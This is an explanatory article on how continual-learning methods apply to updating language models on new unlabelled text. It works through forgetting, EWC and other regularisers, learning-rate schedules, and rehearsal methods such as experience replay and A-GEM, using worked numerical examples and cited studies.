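# Regularisation, rehearsal and parameter expansion: how well three families of continual-learning methods transfer to updating language models on unlabelled text

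## Updating a language model on new text, and why it forgets

Continual learning is the study of how to train a neural network on one body of data after another without losing what it learned earlier. Researchers developed most of its methods on sequences of labelled tasks, such as classifying one set of images and then another. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from unlabelled text, and their developers have to update them as new text appears. Whether the older methods help depends on how a language model learns and what goes wrong when its training resumes.

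### Learning by prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the text does go on with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. The cross-entropy loss of a text of T tokens is the average of these values:

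L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Training computes the gradient of this loss, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. The next token in the text serves as the label, so nobody has to annotate the data, which is why this is called self-supervised learning.

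Masked-token prediction is the main variant. Models such as BERT are given a passage with some tokens hidden and predict them from the words on both sides, with the same loss summed over the hidden positions. Today's text-generating models predict the next token, but much of the early research on updating used masked-token models.

A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June. Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended access to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. This happened after the cutoff, so the model's system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a user's message) had to include a notice about it, which Willison (2026) reproduced in August. Such a notice works for a handful of facts. Search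 tools can fetch many more when a user asks a question, but they don't change the model's parameters.

### Continual pretraining

The thorough way to update a language model is to retrain it from random parameters on the old and new text together, which means repeating the computation of the original training. Continual pretraining instead keeps the existing model and trains it on the new text with the same loss, as if that text had come at the end of the original corpus.

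Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, updated a model of 3 billion parameters month by month and nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less compute. To do this, they had to mix in old text and choose the learning rate carefully. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, improved Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, for work in law, tax and journalism. The final training run cost less than 450,000 dollars in GPU time, and the whole programme cost roughly 40 million dollars, including staff, experiments and reusable infrastructure. Both figures cover later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, as well as continual pretraining.

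*Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides the shifts caused by new text into changes of time, content and language. Li and colleagues built a stream of the first kind from 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dated from May 2013 to July 2024. Each release is much like the one before, and the difficulty comes from the length of the stream. Updating a model on a law publisher's archive is a change of content, or domain. Teaching German to a model trained on English is a change of language, which is usually the most severe of the three.

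### How new text damages old predictions

A language model forgets when training on new data worsens its performance on old text, facts or skills. A toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens, "the", "of" and the German "der", shows how this happens. Its last layer receives the context as a vector h and stores one weight vector for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its weight vector with h. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to token t's weight vector is (pₜ − yₜ)h, where pₜ is the token's probability and yₜ is 1 if that token came next in the text and 0 otherwise.

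Suppose an English context continues with "the" and a German one with "der". Before the update, the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the English context and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the German one. Both context vectors have length 1, and they partly overlap, with a dot product of 0.5. Training uses only the German context, with a step size of 1. The first step changes the German scores by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9. The English context uses the same weight vectors, so its scores change too, by half as much.

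| | Probability of "der" (German) | German loss | Probability of "the" (English) | English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| After one step | 0.31 | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| After two steps | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The update used no English text, so the loss did not measure the damage to the English predictions. If the two context vectors had been at right angles, those predictions would not have changed. Interference comes from shared parameters, and a real language model shares nearly all of its parameters across all of its texts.

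The output layer also matters in practice. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, point out that training lowers the score of a token absent from the new text at every position and never raises it. Adam, the usual optimiser, worsens this because it rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so tiny gradients that always point the same way produce nearly full-sized steps. The team trained models on Korean while holding fixed the output weights with the weakest gradients. In five settings, with models of roughly 0.5 to 1.4 billion parameters, this removed between 31 and 51 per cent of the forgetting without impairing the learning of Korean. When the new data was English instruction text, with few unfamiliar tokens, freezing the output layer did little to reduce forgetting, and much more of the damage lay in the middle layers.

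How much a model forgets depends heavily on how different the new text is from the old. In the same experiments, the loss of one 410-million-parameter model on its old domains rose by about 0.04 nats after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with far more data. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and reached a loss of 2.17 on held-out Pile text. Training on another 300 billion tokens of newer English text raised that loss to 2.44, while training on 200 billion tokens of German instead raised it to 3.56. A model of about 10 billion parameters forgot only slightly less on the English sequence. Its loss rose by 0.23, from 1.75 to 1.98, compared with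 0.27 for the smaller model.

### Measuring what stays and what arrives

An update needs at least two scores. Acquisition is how much of the new material the model learns, which can be measured by the fall in loss on held-out new text. Retention is how much of the old material it keeps, and the rise in loss on old text measures the shortfall. After two steps the toy model had acquired 1.72 nats of German and forgotten 0.27 nats of English. Ibrahim and colleagues' German run ended at a German loss of 1.11, lower than the 1.17 reached by a model trained on German alone. Judged only by its German loss, the run would have looked like a complete success, because that score does not measure forgetting.

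Many studies report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 35 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 35 equally likely tokens. The German update raised perplexity on the Pile from about 9 to about 35. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text into tokens differently, because perplexity is calculated per token. This problem doesn't arise when comparing one model before and after an update, provided its tokeniser stays the same.

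Loss averages over all the text, including commas and common words, so it is a poor measure of whether a model has retained a particular fact. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, used fill-in-the-blank probes such as "Dante was born in ___". An exact-match score is the percentage of blanks that the model fills with exactly the stored answer. It is easy to interpret but gives no credit for a correct answer worded differently.

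Their probes test three kinds of facts. Some should survive the update unchanged, like Barack Obama's birthplace. Others are new, such as the winner of an election held after the first training. The rest are facts that the new text contradicts. Cristiano Ronaldo moved from Juventus to Manchester United in 2021, so a model that still names Juventus as his club after training on the later news has kept a fact it should have replaced. A rise in loss on old text is therefore not always a sign of harm. A model that has learned of the transfer should have a slightly higher loss on a 2019 article about Ronaldo at Juventus.

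### Stability, plasticity and the learning rate

Stability is a network's ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn more. Much of the literature treats them as opposites, so that any gain in one reduces the other. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Forgetting in Language Models*, arguing that a model can have both if it has spare capacity and part of its training objective rewards it for keeping old predictions.

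Their test used two small models of 6 million parameters, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing predictions on text the models had generated themselves. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the saturated one lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Developers often train models well beyond the compute-optimal point because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards, and Marek and colleagues report that some are trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. A model may therefore have little spare capacity when it is updated, though it is hard to infer from networks this tiny how much today's large models have.

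The most common way to control the balance between learning and forgetting is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The rate usually climbs from zero to its peak during a warm-up lasting a small fraction of the steps, then decays, often along a cosine curve: rate = low + ½(high − low)(1 + cos πs), where s goes from 0 to 1 over the decay. Large early steps make fast progress, and smaller later steps let the model settle. Training therefore ends at a very low rate, and anyone who resumes it must decide whether to raise the rate again, which is called re-warming. Ibrahim and colleagues found that staying at the low final rate caused the least forgetting, but on German it also gave the least learning. Re-warming to the original peak and decaying again improved learning and increased forgetting. "Infinite" schedules are meant to avoid re-warming. In the schedule that *Beyond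 Cosine Decay* (2025) tests, the rate settles at a constant middle value while new data keeps arriving, and decays only to produce a model for release. The next update starts from a copy saved before that decay.

A low learning rate also slows training. Marek and colleagues found that, once the rate was low, halving it again roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same loss on the new text. This complicates comparisons between methods, because almost any method will seem to forget little if its learning rate is low enough.

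### Three families of remedy

Continual-learning methods against forgetting fall into three broad families.

Regularisation adds a term to the loss that penalises changes to the old model's parameters or outputs. The difficulty is penalising harmful changes without also penalising useful ones.

Rehearsal means continuing to train the model on old data, stored or generated, alongside the new. In the toy example, that would mean mixing English sentences in with the German ones, which would use training steps that could have gone to German.

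Parameter expansion adds parameters for the new data and freezes some or all of the old ones. The frozen parameters cannot change, but the added ones can still alter the model's answers on old text unless the method switches them off for that text.

Researchers designed most of these methods for a much tidier setting than a stream of text. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines that setting as a series of tasks, each with its own inputs and labels. A network might first learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and then cars from lorries. Every picture is labelled, the switch from animals to vehicles happens at a known moment, and the animal labels remain correct afterwards. When a language model is instead trained on November's web crawl and then December's, most of the December pages are of the same kinds as before. One page might report that a country has a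 new prime minister and the next might repeat an old bread recipe, with no label to indicate which of the two should overwrite what the model already holds.

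## Regularisation: penalising change to the old model

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known regularisation method. They reasoned that a large network has many parameter settings that perform equally well, so a good solution for the new data probably lies near the old one. EWC therefore penalises changes to the old parameters, most heavily for those that matter most to the old predictions.

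### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Suppose a model with parameters θ has trained on old data D_A and now receives new data D_B. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each parameter setting in light of both:

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on the new data with its sign reversed, summed over all examples. The last term does not depend on θ, so it does not affect training. The middle term contains all the information training needs from the old data. If a developer could compute it, updating on D_B alone would be as good as training on both datasets together.

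Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it close to the old parameters θ*. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps. A Taylor expansion describes a function near a point by its value, slope and curvature there. The value is a constant. The slope is zero if the old training ended at a minimum, which leaves the curvature:

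−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*) + constant

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A distribution with a quadratic log-probability is Gaussian, and this one is centred on θ*. It is narrow in directions where the old loss curves sharply and wide where the old loss is nearly flat.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. EWC first replaces it with N_A·F, where N_A is the number of old examples and F is the Fisher information matrix, which requires only first derivatives. It then keeps only the diagonal of F, one number Fᵢ for each parameter. This ignores parameters that compensate for one another, and Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found that the diagonal missed almost all the curvature in a small image generator. Finally, a coefficient λ, which the developer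 tunes, takes the place of N_A. The loss becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, which is where the word "elastic" comes from. Each spring ties one parameter to its old value with stiffness λFᵢ.

The derivation also suggests a size for λ. In practice L_B is an average over the N_B new examples, and dividing every term by N_B makes the coefficient N_A/N_B. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and updated on 10 billion, λ would be about 1,000. Because the derivation relies on so many approximations, developers instead search for a value that works.

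### What Fisher information measures

The Fisher information of a parameter is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability:

Fᵢ = average over old inputs x, and over outputs y drawn from the old model, of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

In the toy model of the previous section, the English context gave "the" a probability of 0.7, "of" 0.2 and "der" 0.1. The gradient of the drawn token's log-probability with respect to the score of "the" is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if the model draws "the" and −0.7 if it draws another token. The Fisher information is the average square of this gradient, 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. For the score of "der" it is 0.09, so in this context EWC would restrain the score of "the" more than twice as strongly. For a token with a probability of one in ten thousand, it is about 0.0001. In each case the Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability,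 which equals the second derivative of the loss with respect to the token's score.

Fisher information also measures how far the predictions move. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) states that the Fisher matrix approximates it for nearby models. For one parameter, the estimate is ½F times the squared change. Raising the score of "the" by 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.00105, against a true divergence of 0.00104. Raising it by 2 gives 0.42, against 0.30. EWC's penalty is therefore a good proxy for changes in predictions when the update is small, but becomes less accurate as the model moves further.

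### One parameter in numbers

If a parameter θ has an old value of 1 and a loss of ½(θ − 3)² on the new data, plain continued training would take it to 3. The EWC penalty moves the minimum to θ = (3 + λF)/(1 + λF).

| | λ = 1 | λ = 100 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 0.0001 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.00 |
| F = 0.01 | 2.98 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| F = 1 | 2.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

F determines which parameters stay near their old values, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty depends only on their product, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing how F was computed.

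When a third dataset arrives, Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method penalises distance from both the parameters learned on the first dataset and those learned on the second. Huszár objected that this counts the first dataset twice, because the second set of parameters was already kept close to the first. His version uses a single penalty, anchored at the latest parameters, and sums the importances from all earlier datasets, so storage stays constant regardless of the number of updates. But because the sum can only grow, the parameters become harder to change over a long series of updates unless the developer discounts the older importances.

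### Distance from the old weights

The simplest relative of EWC drops the importances and penalises every parameter equally for moving from its old value, using the L2 penalty (α/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)². Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended it as the standard baseline for adapting image classifiers. They contrasted it with weight decay, which is common in language-model training and penalises distance from zero. In the original training, the old data counteracts the pull towards zero wherever fitting that data requires a large weight. An update no longer trains on the old data, so weight decay can itself cause forgetting.

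An L2 penalty restrains every parameter equally, which is inefficient when their importances differ widely. Suppose a model has three parameters with the three values of F in the table, and each would move from 1 to 3 on the new data. EWC with λ = 100 leaves them at 2.98, 2.00 and 1.02. By the quadratic approximation, the old loss rises by about 0.005 nats, and the new loss falls by 3.5 out of a possible 6. An L2 penalty that limits the old loss to the same rise would let each parameter move by only 0.10, and the new loss would fall by just 0.6. If the three importances were equal, the two penalties would be identical. EWC's advantage therefore depends on how much the true importances vary and how well the developer can estimate them.

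Synaptic intelligence estimates them differently. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, credit each parameter with its share of the fall in loss during the old training. At every step they multiply the parameter's gradient by the change in its value, and they add up these products with the sign reversed to get a total ω. The importance is

Ω = ω / (Δ² + ξ)

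where Δ is the distance the parameter travelled over the whole run and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a parameter moved by 0.5 and accounted for 0.02 of the fall in loss, its Ω is 0.08. If it achieved the same fall by moving only 0.1, its Ω is 2. The penalty then has EWC's form, with Ω in place of F.

EWC measures importance at the final parameters, while synaptic intelligence accumulates it throughout training. Zenke and colleagues showed that on a simple quadratic loss whose parameters do not interact, Ω matches the curvature up to a constant factor. The running total adds little computation, but whoever trains the original model has to record it, and a developer who downloads an open-weight model receives only the final parameters.

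### RecAdam: a penalty that fades

RecAdam, a variant of the Adam optimiser, is designed for developers who have only the finished model. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, began with the EWC derivation and then assumed that every parameter has the same Fisher information. The importances collapse into one coefficient γ, which they set to 5,000, and the result is the plain L2 penalty. No old data is needed. What they added is a schedule:

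L = a(t)·L_B + (1 − a(t))·(γ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)², with a(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The weight a(t) rises from near 0 to near 1 around step t₀, and k controls how abruptly. With t₀ = 500 and k = 0.1, both within the ranges they searched, the penalty has 99.3 per cent of the weight at step 450, half at step 500 and 0.7 per cent at step 550.

RecAdam also changes where the penalty enters the optimiser. Adam's usual rescaling would weaken the penalty's pull towards the old values for parameters with large gradients on the new data. RecAdam therefore applies the penalty separately, with the same strength for every parameter.

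Chen and colleagues built RecAdam for fine-tuning on labelled tasks, where only the score on the new task counted. In their experiments, they started from random parameters and relied on the penalty to restore the pretrained ones before learning began. The schedule helps much less when an update starts from the old model. At first the penalty is zero, because the parameters haven't changed, and the new data has almost no weight. By the time the new data has its full weight, the penalty has nearly gone. Unless the developer lengthened the schedule to match, a run of many thousands of steps would be mostly plain continued training. *AdaptSum* (2021) still used RecAdam for a second phase of pretraining a text-generating model, partly because the data from the first phase is usually unavailable.

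### Learning without forgetting: a penalty on outputs

A developer can also penalise changes in the model's predictions rather than in its parameters. Li and Hoiem (2016) developed this method, *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF), for image classifiers. They first run the old network on every new image and record the probabilities it assigns to the old labels. They then add outputs for the new labels and train the network with two losses, one for predicting the correct new label and one for matching the recorded probabilities. Before comparing the recorded and current probabilities, they take the square root of each and rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives small probabilities more influence. For example, recorded probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

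The method uses only new images, so its protection depends on how well they represent the old ones. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images may be a poor sample of the old domain. The same limit applies to text. On a German corpus, LwF compares the old and new models only in German contexts, so it protects English predictions only through the parameters that the two languages share. A new month of web pages resembles the old text far more closely, so the comparison covers much more of what the model should retain.

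In language models, the penalty can also conflict with the new training text. Li and Hoiem's image classifiers avoided this because their old and new labels had separate outputs, so a network could keep its old answer about an image while learning a new one. A language model uses the same vocabulary to predict old and new text. In the toy example, the next token in the German text is "der", to which the old model gave a probability of 0.1. If the two losses have equal weight and the square-root step is left out, the best compromise for that context is a probability of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. The penalty therefore holds back the prediction that the update is supposed to teach. Computing the penalty on old or generated text avoids most of this conflict, but makes the method a form of rehearsal.

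Recording the old model's outputs in advance becomes impractical at this scale. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the outputs for 10 billion tokens of text would fill 2 petabytes. The alternatives are to store only the most likely tokens at each position or to run the old model alongside the new one. Running the old model adds about a third to the computation needed for training, since a forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation of a full training step.

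### A low learning rate as a restraint

Li and Hoiem describe the low learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning as "an indirect mechanism" for preserving what a network has learned. It is indirect because the amount of change it allows also depends on the number of training steps. In the numerical example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 reduces the parameter's distance from the new optimum by 1 per cent at each step. After 69 steps the parameter has moved from 1 to 2, which is where EWC with λF = 1 would leave it. After 500 steps it has reached 2.99, while EWC still holds it at 2.

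A low learning rate also takes no account of which parameters matter to the old predictions, so it is closer to the plain L2 penalty than to EWC. It needs no old data or extra memory, and every update requires a learning rate anyway. In their monthly web stream, Li and colleagues settled on a peak rate 30 times smaller than the one used for initial pretraining, so any penalty they added came on top of a learning rate that already strongly limited change.

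Setting the learning rate separately for each layer restrains some layers more than others. Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, used a 14-layer model and divided the rate by a constant for each layer below the top. With the largest constant they tried, 2.6, the bottom layer's rate was about 250,000 times smaller than the top layer's, which almost froze the bottom layer.

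### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

EWC stores each parameter's old value and importance as well as its current value. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each of these two extra sets of numbers takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, which adds 28 gigabytes in total.

| Method | Extra data stored during the update | Extra memory at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, synaptic intelligence | Old weights and importances | 28 GB |
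| Plain L2, RecAdam | Old weights | 14 GB |
| LwF, with the old model running alongside | Old weights | 14 GB, plus working memory |
| Low learning rate | Nothing | 0 |

Storing everything at 32 bits doubles these figures. A common set-up for training with Adam uses 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser's running averages, or 112 gigabytes in all. EWC adds a quarter to that at 16 bits and half at 32 bits. The extra memory is inconvenient but would seldom rule the method out, because developers already split these quantities across several GPUs. Li and colleagues note that both EWC and LwF increased memory use and running time in their tests, but did not give the other methods extra tokens to compensate.

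### What a language model can supply

EWC assumes that the switch from old data to new is known, that the old parameters are at or near an optimum, and that data is available to estimate each parameter's importance. LwF and RecAdam also require a known switch, because both compare the model with a saved copy, but they don't use importance estimates.

The switch is the easiest requirement to meet, because the developer chooses the date when an update starts. The model on that date becomes the anchor. In the monthly stream, Li and colleagues anchored each update to the previous month's model. But the switch does not identify which facts should change. If a parameter helps the model name Juventus as Ronaldo's club, it is important to the old predictions, and EWC protects it just as strongly after he leaves the club.

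It is more doubtful that the old model is at an optimum. Pretraining usually ends when the budget runs out, often while the loss is still slowly falling. The slope is then not quite zero, but EWC drops it from the Taylor expansion, so the penalty discourages some changes that would also have improved predictions on old text. Huszár's step from the Hessian to the Fisher information also assumes near-perfect predictions on the old task, which no model can achieve on text. However, it is enough for the model's probabilities to match how often each token actually comes next, and a well-trained model roughly satisfies this on text like its training data.

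*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares several ways to estimate importance using the Fisher information. The exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every possible output, which means 100,000 gradients at each position for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Sampling one output from the model's own probabilities takes less computation. Neither method needs labels. The "empirical" Fisher uses the correct output from the data, so it needs labelled images for an image classifier. For a language model it can use any text, because the next token is the label.

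As a further shortcut, many implementations average the gradients over a batch before squaring them, so positive and negative gradients cancel. For the score of "the", the average squared gradient is 0.21, but the square of an average over 128 independent draws is typically about 0.0016. On a small image benchmark, van de Ven found that λ had to be orders of magnitude larger with this shortcut than with the exact calculation. A language model's loss is already an average over every token in a passage, so squaring even a single passage's gradient has a similar effect.

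Choosing the text on which to estimate the importances is harder. The old "task" was training on trillions of tokens, which outsiders can rarely access. Arumae and colleagues had a good substitute when they updated RoBERTa, a masked-token model, on biomedical articles. They estimated the importances on samples of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent of an 18-billion-token collection of unlabelled books, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Gathering gradients for a million passages took about five days on one GPU. At that speed, the 0.1 per cent sample, roughly 42,000 passages, would take about five hours.

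A small sample can be misleading because a few passages have enormous gradients. In the collection Arumae and colleagues used, the largest sum of squared gradients for a passage was about 17,500 times the mean. In an otherwise typical sample of 42,000 passages, that one passage would account for more than a quarter of the total importance. They therefore also tried choosing passages evenly across the range of gradient sizes.

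Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, used labelled data instead. They trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma2, an open-weight model from Google, on Lithuanian web text. They used MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, as a substitute for the original training data, and computed the empirical Fisher from its answers. They concede that this choice still needs theoretical justification. The resulting Fisher measures which parameters matter for answering exam questions in English. A parameter that matters mainly for French prose or computer code could receive an importance near zero, and EWC would leave it free to change. They also had little guidance on how strong to make the penalty, and tried λ from 0 to 10¹².

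Jang and colleagues avoided the question by choosing RecAdam, which needs no old corpus. They doubted that importance-based penalties suit language models, because it is very hard to locate where a model stores a given piece of knowledge. The drawback of RecAdam is that it applies the same penalty strength to every parameter. A developer who has a representative sample of the old text can use it once to estimate the importances, or mix it into the training text for the update.

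## Rehearsal: training on old data again

Rehearsal continues to train on old data instead of reducing it to one importance value per parameter, as EWC does. In the toy model from the first section, rehearsal means that every training step on the German context also includes the English one.

| | German contexts used | English contexts used | German loss | English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.36 |
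| Two German steps | 2 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| One mixed step | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| Two mixed steps | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

One mixed step takes as much compute as two German steps, since both process two contexts. It prevents the damage to English, but the model learns much less German. A second mixed step makes up most of the difference in German but doubles the compute.

### Experience replay

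The standard form of rehearsal is experience replay, which Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) describe as a short loop in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*. The program takes a batch of new examples and draws an equally large batch at random from a buffer of old ones. It makes one gradient step on the two batches together, then selects which new examples to add to the buffer. In their tests on image classifiers, each batch held ten images and the smallest buffers held one image per class.

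When the buffer is small, the rule for filling it matters. Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of everything seen so far, even if the length of the stream is unknown. The first M items fill the buffer. When the nth item arrives after that, the program picks a random whole number from 1 to n. If the number is M or less, the new item replaces the one in that slot, and otherwise the program discards it. The new item therefore enters with probability M/n. An older item was in the buffer with probability M/(n − 1) and keeps its place with probability 1 − 1/n, so the probability that it is still there is also M/n.

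This rule doesn't need labels or task boundaries, so it works on raw text. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) applies it to fixed-length chunks of tokens. The system also has a ring buffer of the most recent chunks, and each replay batch mixes chunks from the reservoir and the ring buffer. The model trains on these batches with the usual next-token loss.

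A small reservoir can miss rare material. If a dialect makes up 0.01 per cent of a stream, a reservoir of 1,000 chunks will probably contain none of it. Chaudhry and colleagues saw the same problem with images. When the buffer held fewer than about three images per class, reservoir sampling lost some early classes. Buffers with a fixed quota for each class did better, but setting quotas requires labels.

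A network may also overfit a small buffer. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) estimates that in one image benchmark, with a buffer of 500 images, an early image is replayed about 5,000 times. Chaudhry and colleagues tested the effect of such repetition on a network that read handwritten digits with 85 per cent accuracy. Further training on ten stored digits alone reduced its accuracy to 40 per cent. When they trained it on the ten digits together with a second task, the same digits rotated by a small angle, the network memorised the ten but still read other digits from the first task better than if it had trained on the second task alone. The new data had acted as a regulariser. This benefit shrank as the tasks became less alike. When the second task was nearly the reverse of the first, accuracy on the first task fell to 30 per cent, lower than with the ten digits alone.

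### What a replay share costs

With a large buffer, drawing every batch uniformly from all the data would be inefficient. After 10 trillion old tokens and 10 billion new ones, only 0.1 per cent of each batch would be new. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect in game-playing agents. Agents trained only from the buffer learned a new game less well the fuller the buffer was. Developers therefore fix the replay share, α, and fill the rest of each batch with new data.

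If an update must include all N new tokens, it has to process N/(1 − α) tokens in total. If the budget is fixed at N tokens instead, only (1 − α)N of them can be new. For 10 billion tokens, this gives:

| Replay share | Total tokens if all new text is kept | Extra compute | New tokens if the budget is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5 billion | 5% | 9.5 billion |
| 25% | 13.3 billion | 33% | 7.5 billion |
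| 50% | 20 billion | 100% | 5 billion |
| 80% | 50 billion | 400% | 2 billion |

When old data makes up 50 per cent of the training tokens, each new token is matched by an old one, so *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) counts this as doubling the computation. Small shares add much less computation, which makes them attractive if they protect enough against forgetting.

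Developers can also weight the old data's loss by a coefficient λ, giving a total loss of L_new + λL_old. If old data makes up a share α of a mixed batch and every example is weighted equally, the average gradient is the same, up to overall scale, as with λ = α/(1 − α). Raising λ takes no extra computation, but it amplifies the noise from a small sample of old text. Marek and colleagues usually made the replay batch a quarter of the size of the new one, so that old data made up 20 per cent of the total, and in some experiments they gave the replay batch a weight of 10.

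### Mix-Review: a share that decays

The replay share can change during training. *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models* (He, Liu and Cho, 2019) proposed Mix-Review, which starts with a large amount of old data and reduces it on each pass over the new data. In the paper's example, the new data is 100,000 lines of dialogue, the mix ratio is 4 and the decay is 0.9. The first pass adds 400,000 pieces of pretraining text, which makes the replay share 80 per cent, and the second adds 360,000. With a decay of 0.7, which the paper also used, the share would fall to 14 per cent by the tenth pass. The paper describes the compute required as comparable to that of standard fine-tuning, but the first pass processes five times as much data.

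He et al. pretrained a model on news and fine-tuned it on everyday conversation. They then asked it about 365 news topics and scored its answers by their overlap with reference descriptions. The pretrained model scored 0.347, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 0.162. The score was 0.226 with an L2 penalty towards the old weights and 0.261 with Mix-Review. Mix-Review also did best on the dialogue itself, with a perplexity of 11.07, compared with 11.19 for the penalty and 11.54 for ordinary fine-tuning.

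Their goal was a better dialogue model, and they chose the mix ratio and decay by performance on dialogue. A developer who wants to preserve the old abilities for their own sake has less reason to let replay fade, because fading leaves those abilities least protected at the end of the update. The ratio also can't be reduced from one pass to the next when a model trains on a large corpus only once, so Jang and colleagues made it decay during training instead.

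### Old gradients as a veto

Another option is to use old examples only to check whether an update would harm performance on old tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, expected that training directly on a small memory would overfit it. Their method, GEM, stores examples from each old task and computes the gradient of the loss on each task's examples and the gradient g of the loss on the new data. A small step on the new data reduces an old task's loss if g has a positive dot product with that task's gradient, and increases it if the dot product is negative. When any dot product is negative, GEM replaces g with the closest vector whose dot product with every old gradient is zero or positive. Finding this vector requires solving a quadratic program with one variable for each old task.

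A-GEM, which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, draws one random batch from all the old tasks together and computes a single reference gradient, g_ref. If g · g_ref is negative, the update becomes

g̃ = g − [(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] g_ref

In the toy model's first step, g · g_ref is −0.105 and g_ref · g_ref is 0.14, so g̃ = g + 0.75 g_ref. A-GEM therefore adds the English gradient with a weight of 0.75, whereas the mixed steps in the table used a weight of 1. The English loss rises by 0.02, compared with 0.13 without the correction. It can still rise because this step is large, and the formula's guarantee against a rise holds only for very small steps.

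On image benchmarks, A-GEM was about 100 times faster than GEM, with similar average accuracy. GEM has the stronger guarantee because it protects each old task separately, but it can block a step that would reduce the average loss on old tasks if that step would increase the loss on one of them. GEM's memory use is prohibitive at the scale of a language model. After 100 monthly updates of a model with 7 billion parameters, GEM's gradients for the old tasks would take up 1.4 terabytes at 16 bits, compared with 14 gigabytes for A-GEM's single gradient.

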